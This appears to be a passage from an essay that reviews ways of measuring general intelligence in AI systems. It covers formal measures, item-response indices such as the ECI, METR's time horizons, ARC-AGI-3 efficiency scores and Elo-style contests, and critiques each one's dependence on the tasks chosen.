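Leike and Hutter also considered ranking agents by dominance instead of a score. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent dominates it. They proved that every agent is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal over them does not set it apart from other agents.

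Their proof starts from the claim that agent X dominates agent Y. If it does, there is a first situation in which X does better from then on by acting differently from Y. But some computable environment leads both agents to that situation, then gives full reward forever to any agent that acts as Y does and nothing to the rest. Y beats X in this environment, so X doesn't dominate Y. Dominance over all computable environments therefore can't rank even AIXI above an agent that does nothing.

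*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a practical reason to care about weights. Some agents certainly do better than AIXI on Earth, because they start out knowing a lot about it. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, even though AIXI would outperform Google's self-driving system in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

### Majumdar's theorems about AGI

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) tries to prove a general theorem that whether an agent counts as an AGI depends on the tasks chosen. The paper defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, a probability for each task, a measure of performance and a budget. The agent must also satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires it to perform well on all but a permitted share of the tasks drawn from the set. Others require it to learn new tasks, use tools, and accurately judge its own chances of success.

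The main theorem is that an agent can be an AGI with one set of task probabilities but not with another. An agent passes the breadth axiom if all the probability is on a task it does well, and fails if all of it is on a task it does badly. Majumdar concludes that a claim that AGI will arrive by a certain date has no formal meaning unless it specifies the tasks. That follows from his definition, and it supports Toner's advice to name a milestone. The Metaculus questions meet this requirement because they list their tasks.

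Several of the stronger claims go beyond their proofs. For example, Majumdar says that an arbitrarily small change in the task probabilities can stop an agent from being an AGI, but the theorem requires a change larger than the tolerated share of failures. Suppose the axiom tolerates 5% failures and the agent fails 1% of the time. Moving 4% of the probability to its worst tasks raises its failures to at most 5%, so it still counts as an AGI. An agent that fails 4.9% of the time could stop counting as one after a change of just over 0.1%.

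The theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap. By this theorem, an agent isn't robust to a change in its tasks, such as rewording, if the change makes it do noticeably worse on any share of them. That is true only if the axiom allows no failures. If rewording makes the agent do worse on 1% of tasks and the axiom allows failures on 5%, the agent still counts as robust.

Another theorem bounds the expected difference between an agent's average score on n practice tasks and its true average over all tasks. The bound is √(2I/n), where I measures how much the agent's final form reveals about which practice tasks it saw. A small I keeps the practice score close to the true one, so good practice results are then good evidence of broad ability. Majumdar infers the opposite, that they are poor evidence when I is small.

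Majumdar also argues that no test of fixed length can determine whether an agent is an AGI for every possible set of task probabilities. The printed proof compares a case where the agent never meets a certain bad task with one where the task comes up more often than the axiom allows. But if the task comes up 6% of the time, the chance of missing it in 1,000 trials is about 1 in 10²⁷, so testers would almost certainly notice the difference. A narrower claim does hold, which is that no fixed number of tests can reliably distinguish an agent just under the allowed failure rate from one just over it.

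His last major theorem is that no program can determine, for every agent's code, whether that agent is an AGI. He uses this to argue that an AI can't certify itself or an improved successor. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to nearly every question about what programs compute.

But Rice's theorem covers programs with unlimited time, while Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget. If the list of tasks is finite, a program could run the agent on each task until the budget ran out. This might take far too long, so an AI may well be unable to certify itself in practice. Even if the theorem applied, it would rule out only a method that works for every agent, and engineers might still verify a particular agent.

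The most useful of these results for the ladder is that, with a finite set of tasks, changing the task probabilities can lower an agent's average score to its score on its worst task, but no further. Majumdar concludes that no definition of AGI can be independent of the task probabilities. But an agent that does every task well passes under any probabilities. Each tier requires this, so the ladder doesn't need task probabilities as long as everyone agrees on the list of tasks.

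### Choosing the tasks openly

Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) proposes making the weighting an explicit part of the measure. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) explains that an agent's *pragmatic general intelligence* is its expected performance when goals are drawn from one chosen probability distribution and environments from another. Legg and Hutter's simplicity weights are one possible choice.

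The law office could use this measure with the weights that favoured C, while a call centre could use weights that favoured D. Both would be right, because each would be ranking the systems for its own purposes. Goertzel's approach makes the disagreement visible, but it includes no rule for deciding whose weights to use for "intelligence" in general.

His *efficient* version also divides performance by the computing the agent uses. If C uses twice as much computing as D on every task, its score with the office's weights falls from 88.2% to 44.1%, and D wins again. Whoever makes the ranking must also choose whether to count the computing used in training, which may change the result.

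José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to test people, animals and machines on common scales, starts instead from the difficulty of each task. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) defines a task's difficulty as roughly the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it and check that it works. Finding the combination of a three-digit lock by trial and error takes up to 1,000 attempts, which gives a difficulty of about 10 bits. A six-digit lock takes up to a million attempts, or about 20 bits of difficulty. Testers can then report how a system's success falls as tasks get harder, which is more informative than an average over easy and hard tasks.

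This gives a principled way to sort tasks, but many different tasks have the same difficulty, so testers still have to decide how many of the 20-bit tasks should be locks and how many should be leases. Difficulty also depends on what the solver already knows. A six-digit lock is easy for someone who has guessed that the combination is the owner's date of birth.

### Measuring the output itself

Another way to avoid choosing tasks would be to measure only the output. K, the length of the shortest program that prints a text, is a poor measure of how much the text contains, because random noise has the highest K and would therefore rank above most authors' writing.

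K can also be very low for work that nobody knows how to produce. A short program can go through every possible text in order and print the first valid proof of a given mathematical statement. If the statement has a proof, that first proof has a low K, even if the program would take longer than the age of the universe to find it.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that accounts for this time, called *logical depth*. The logical depth of a text is how long the shortest program that prints it, or one only slightly longer, takes to run. The table compares four outputs.

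| Output | K | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Low | Low |
| A million coin tosses | High | Low |
| The best moves in a million chess positions that a simple rule selects | Low | Very high, as far as anyone knows |
| The word "yes" | Low | Low |

Coin tosses are shallow because the shortest program for them just stores and prints them. The chess moves are deep because their short program has to compute them, and a program that stored them instead would be far longer.

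Depth fits the idea of a difficult output better than K does, but it still depends on the reference machine and on how much longer than the shortest program a program can be and still count. It also doesn't measure value. Scrambling a text a trillion times by a fixed rule would give a deep but useless result if there is no shortcut. And a photocopier can produce a deep text without repeating the computation that first generated it.

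Neither measure takes account of the request. If "yes" is the right answer both to a question that mathematicians have argued about for a century and to whether a lease allows pets, it has the same K and depth in each case, because the text is the same.

Yudkowsky's measure of *optimisation power* includes a goal. If a share s of all possible outcomes are at least as good as the one the system achieved, the system's optimisation power is −log₂(s) bits. That is about 10 bits when s is one in a thousand and about 20 when it is one in a million.

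Ten different books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders. A robot that is meant to put them in alphabetical order and succeeds scores 21.8 bits. If the outcomes distinguish only which book comes first, the robot scores 3.3 bits for the same arrangement.

The result also depends on the goal. The alphabetical shelf may be no better than average for an owner who wants the books arranged by height. A robot that shelves the books at random still gets the full 21.8 bits if the owner happened to want exactly that order.

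## Measures built from test results

Testers can't try an AI system on every task, so they estimate its abilities from a sample, and whoever picks the sample decides which tasks count. Researchers try to reduce the effect of that choice in several ways. They look for a single ability that could explain many scores, rate what each question demands, use human working time as a common unit, or measure how efficiently a system learns.

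### One ability behind many scores

*Item-response theory*, which psychologists use for exams, estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. *Messier* (2026), which pools results from many tests of AI agents, uses its simplest version, the Rasch model. The chance that a system succeeds at a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

where θ is the system's ability and β is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if the ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 95% if it is three units higher.

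This makes it possible to compare systems that took different tests. Suppose system E took an easy test, F took a hard one, and G took both. G's two scores show how much the tests differ in difficulty, so E and F can be placed on the same scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a similar formula for whole *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions:

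score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. If a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, α is high, because a small rise in C takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Adding the same number to every C and D changes none of the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to zero. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

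The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same method to new results as they arrive. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scores 142.7, its o3 (April 2025) 147.1, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) 154.0. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would reach about 168 by November 2026. Gemini 3 Pro's uncertainty range, 151.5 to 158.4, covers about six months of progress at the same rate, so a gap of two or three points between models means little.

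### Two pools of tests, two rankings

Suppose system E succeeds at 90% of document tasks and 50% of phone tasks, while system F succeeds at 70% of each. Two testers each build a pool of 100 equally hard tasks and use the Rasch formula to estimate ability. They set zero on the ability scale at the difficulty of the tasks.

| Pool | E passes | F passes | Ability of E | Ability of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
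| 80 document tasks, 20 phone tasks | 82 | 70 | 1.52 | 0.85 |
| 20 document tasks, 80 phone tasks | 58 | 70 | 0.32 | 0.85 |

System E ranks higher in one pool of tasks and system F in the other. Giving the tasks different difficulties wouldn't resolve this, because the Rasch formula always ranks systems that attempt the same tasks by how many they pass. Although the formula adjusts for test difficulty, it can't correct for a pool with too many document tasks.

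In Ho and colleagues' version, a benchmark on which stronger models do no better than weaker ones gets a shallow slope, so it hardly affects any model's capability score. If most of the benchmarks in the pool are about documents, a phone test on which different systems do well may also get a shallow slope and count for little. Ho and colleagues say that their estimates depend on the choice of benchmarks, which probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, which is the problem the law office had when it split its lease task into ten.

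Reversals like the one between E and F happen with real systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 69.9% to 61.2% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, but lost 51.4% to 53.9% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows.

The size of a lead also varies from test to test. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra passed legal assignments at more than twice Fable 5.2's rate but led by only 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that Astra's score on that exam covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers only 113.

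Ho and colleagues' predictions from a common factor still account for 81% of the variation, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The prediction errors differ by model family. Claude models do better than predicted at programming and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken, and Gemini models tend to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second factor, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness".

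Ranking models on other pools of tests often gives a similar order. *Messier* ranked models using its own collection of agent tests, and the results broadly agreed with the ECI. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, found that two of its main findings kept the same direction when it replaced the ECI with a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis.

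Sometimes one model ranks first whatever weights are used. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Claude Fable 5 led all eight of Artificial Analysis's specialised indices, including those for law, medicine and engineering. It would therefore have come first in any weighted average of the eight. The order of the models below it varied by field.

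Conclusions about the speed of progress can also depend on the pool of tests. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not been training for such conditions, but it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before the other measures sped up.

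The strength of the common factor depends on how developers train their models as well as on the tasks. A model trained only to make phone calls would score badly on the ECI, however well it made them. An index like the ECI is good evidence of how a general model will do on another benchmark of a familiar kind, but poor evidence of how it will do on a task unlike any benchmark.

### Rating what each question demands

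A benchmark score of 70% doesn't explain why a system failed the other 30%. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain failures by rating the questions themselves. Written rubrics describe levels of demand on 18 scales, which cover thinking skills and kinds of knowledge. Level 0 means a question hardly needs the ability, and 5+ means it needs more than the rubric's highest example.

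The resulting collection is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first version of ADeLe has 16,108 text questions from 20 existing benchmarks. Each question has 18 ratings, for a total of nearly 290,000.

For example, a question about whether a farm lease allows subletting might need level 3 reading, level 4 legal knowledge and no arithmetic. If a system usually succeeds on questions that need legal knowledge up to level 3 and fails above that, testers can predict that it will get this question wrong, even if it reads very well. Zhou and colleagues use the ratings to train a program that predicts whether a system will answer new questions correctly, including questions from benchmarks the program has not seen. They report that it predicts well.

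The rubric sets each question's level, so the level doesn't change when stronger systems appear. In the ECI, by contrast, every new result can slightly change the scores of old models.

The ratings still depend on the choice of the 18 scales and the questions. All the questions are text, so the ratings don't measure how well a system would calm an angry client on the phone. If one system is better at law and another at arithmetic, ranking them still requires weighting those abilities. One system should dominate another more often across 18 abilities than across thousands of separate tasks, but the dominant system is sure to do better at a task only if the scales include everything the task needs.

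The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, has a simpler set of scales for the public. For the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, experts rated AI from level 1 to level 5 in nine areas. At level 5, AI can do everything covered by the corresponding human ability. The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024:

- Level 3: language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision.
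- Level 2: social interaction; problem solving; critical thinking; handling objects; robotic intelligence.

These levels are now two years out of date, and even at the time no single system had all of them. The OECD's example of level 3 creativity is AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while language models were at level 2. The experts also built the scales by putting what AI had already achieved at the bottom and what remained at the top, which the OECD says is part of why every rating was 2 or 3.

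A step on one OECD scale isn't equal to a step on another. The problem of models inventing facts isn't resolved until level 5 on the knowledge scale, while critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 on the critical thinking scale. An average of the nine ratings would therefore mean little. Level 5 could also belong to either of the two human tiers, because "human ability" in language might mean what one speaker can do or what all speakers can do together.

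### Human working time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the time a task takes a human expert as the measure of its difficulty. METR works it out in three steps:

1. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks. It averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
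3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which that chance is 50%.

The curve has the same shape as in item-response theory, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of estimated difficulty. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

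A model's time horizon depends heavily on the reliability threshold. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first measured the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The curve through those two points gives it a 63% chance of success on a two-hour task, a 33% chance on a 16-hour task, and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The seven-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because METR has too few very short tasks to measure it and a few broken tasks could change it greatly. Still, a 50% horizon of nearly five hours is of little use to someone who needs work done correctly 99 times out of 100.

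A 50% horizon also combines tasks a system can do with tasks it can't. METR estimates GPT-5's at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. So the time a task takes people explains only part of what makes it hard for GPT-5.

METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs tasks that an agent often fails to find the point where it fails half the time, but the best agents now pass most of the long ones. Suppose an agent passes 90% of the longest tasks in a suite, which take 16 hours. The 50% point then lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on how steeply success is assumed to fall as tasks get longer. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.4, roughly the slope for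 Opus 4.5, the horizon is 720 hours, but if each doubling lowers them by 0.8, the horizon is 107 hours.

This was already a problem before METR added the warning in May 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. In March 2026, METR also corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less (METR, 2026).

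Longer tasks would help, but each one would take METR's paid contractors days or weeks. Most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). A commenter on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests using an AI to estimate how long a task would take people. Testers could check its estimates on short tasks, but not on the untimed tasks they would need it for.

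The horizon also depends on METR's choice of tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the graph is almost no evidence about real automation, because the tasks are contrived and the people who timed them were a small, biased sample. METR partly agrees. It acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and that agents do worse on messier work. It also acknowledges that the people it times are more like new hires than experienced staff who know the project.

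Horizons agree well with results on other tests, so Witkin goes too far. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability C predicts its horizon by the formula e^(3.69C − 4.58), which gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. The formula accounts for 85% of the variation. This is good evidence that the graph tracks real progress in the kinds of work that benchmarks cover, but much weaker evidence about work involving phone calls or law firms.

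### How efficiently a system learns

A system may pass a test because its developers trained it on thousands of similar questions. Chollet therefore argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that testers should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the idea, quotes the four factors in his measure: the scope of the tasks, how much they differ from what the system has seen (*generalization difficulty*), what it knew at the start (*priors*) and how much practice it has had (*experience*). A system gets more credit for success at unfamiliar tasks and less if it needed a lot of prior knowledge or practice.

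For example, suppose two people learn Portuguese equally well in six months, but only one of them already spoke Spanish. An ordinary exam would give them the same mark. Chollet's measure would rate the one who spoke no Spanish higher, because she started with less relevant knowledge.

The measure can't be applied exactly because, like the Legg–Hutter measure, it relies on the complexity K, which isn't computable. Testers would also need to know everything a system had practised, which developers rarely publish. Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles called ARC, now the first in the ARC-AGI series.

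In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, the solver plays a simple game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, so that extensive reading gives little advantage.

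*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores efficiency by counting actions in the game. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 100%. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten people who had never played the game. If that person needs 20 actions, an AI that needs 25 scores 64%, and one that needs 40 scores 25%. An AI that needs only 10 still scores 100%.

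Scores rose very quickly in 2026:

| Month | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own settings | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both of Astra's scores on the same day. In the Standard set-up, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Each score is the best for its set-up, and the two come from different settings for how much the model thinks. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard set-up, at a cost of about $26,000, and 98.6% with the Provider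 Adapter, at about $17,000.

The same difference explains the two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model could not refer back to why it had made earlier moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recommends keeping the reasoning and condensing old text.

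Each score measures a different combination of model and memory. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fairer comparison between companies, but the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer can get with the provider's features. Chollet accepts publicly available settings that were not made for the benchmark, if the tester reports them and the cost. He rejects software built to solve the puzzles, because some of the intelligence is then the programmer's. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game, with software written for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

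Measuring efficiency by the number of actions also ignores how much computing a system uses. A system that spends a million dollars on computing before each move can score 100%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, found that systems of similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

ARC-AGI was meant to depend less on particular tasks than other benchmarks do, but it still covers one family of puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that it may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. Some evidence for this comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, which describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved on the previous Opus far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor in one game with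 an unusual combination of rules. These results would make sense if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3 after the format became public, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

Learning over a longer period may be harder for AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's 99.9% is strong evidence about unfamiliar puzzle games that take minutes or hours, but much weaker evidence about learning a trade over three years.

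### Which tiers the measures can address

These measures can show that a system is below a tier, or give evidence about part of a tier, but none can show that a system has reached one, because each uses only a sample of tasks.

| Measure | What sets its scale | Where it can give evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | AI results on questions with known answers | Parts of both human tiers, and beyond them if the answers can be checked |
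| ADeLe | Written levels of demand | Parts of both human tiers |
| OECD indicators | Full human ability at level 5 | Both human tiers, but not beyond |
| METR's time horizon | Time taken by skilled professionals | One expert, up to about 16 hours of software work |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Actions taken by first-time players | One untrained human |

Most of these scales stop working above the second tier. A task that no group of people can finish has no human completion time. An AI that plays an ARC-AGI-3 game twice as efficiently as the human standard gets the same score as one that only matches the standard. The ECI has no maximum, but someone still has to write the questions and know the correct answers.

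### Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check

Testers can measure abilities beyond their own if they can check answers they couldn't find themselves. For example, a tester can multiply two secret prime numbers and ask a system for the factors. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, but finding it becomes extremely hard as the numbers get longer. The tester can keep adding digits and record where each system fails, so scores aren't capped at human ability.

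It measures only one skill, though. Open mathematical problems test a wider range of skills, but nobody knows how hard they are until somebody solves them. On Epoch AI's Erdős problems, four of the five models solved nothing in a single attempt, so the test couldn't rank those four. Ho and colleagues' formula has the same problem with very hard benchmarks. If nearly every model scores close to zero, D must be high, but the data hardly constrain how high. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high.

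AI systems could also set problems for each other. One system might hide a flaw in a long program and record where it is, and another would have to find it. The problems could then become harder than any person could write or solve. But such tests would favour tasks where the setter can know the answer in advance over tasks like designing a vaccine.

### Contests between systems

In a contest, the opponent sets the difficulty. Chess organisations use *Elo ratings*, in which a player's expected score against an opponent is

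1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. This is the Rasch formula in different units, with an opponent's strength in place of a task's difficulty. A player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%.

The scale continues past human level because each system only needs to play others near its own strength, whereas a test against one fixed opponent stops being useful once a system wins every game. Suppose a program scores 91% against the best human, and each of the next four versions scores 91% against the one before it. The fifth version is about 2,000 points above the human, although a match between them would show only that it nearly always wins.

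Ratings also depend on the pool of players. If E usually beats F, F usually beats G, and G usually beats E, no set of ratings can predict all three results. Which of them is rated highest depends on how often each pair plays. The best player in a pool may also be far from optimal, as Go professionals were before AlphaGo.

Contests work best when the rules decide who won. On Arena, a website that compares AI systems, users vote between two answers without knowing which system wrote which. That is reasonable for questions of taste and for work the users understand. But if two systems summarise a complicated lease and one misses a clause that the voter would also miss, the voter may choose whichever summary is better written. Once systems are better at a task than their judges, their ratings may keep rising because they have become more persuasive. Persuasiveness doesn't affect a result decided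 by a proof checker or the rules of chess, but a law firm can't use either to find out which system gives better advice.
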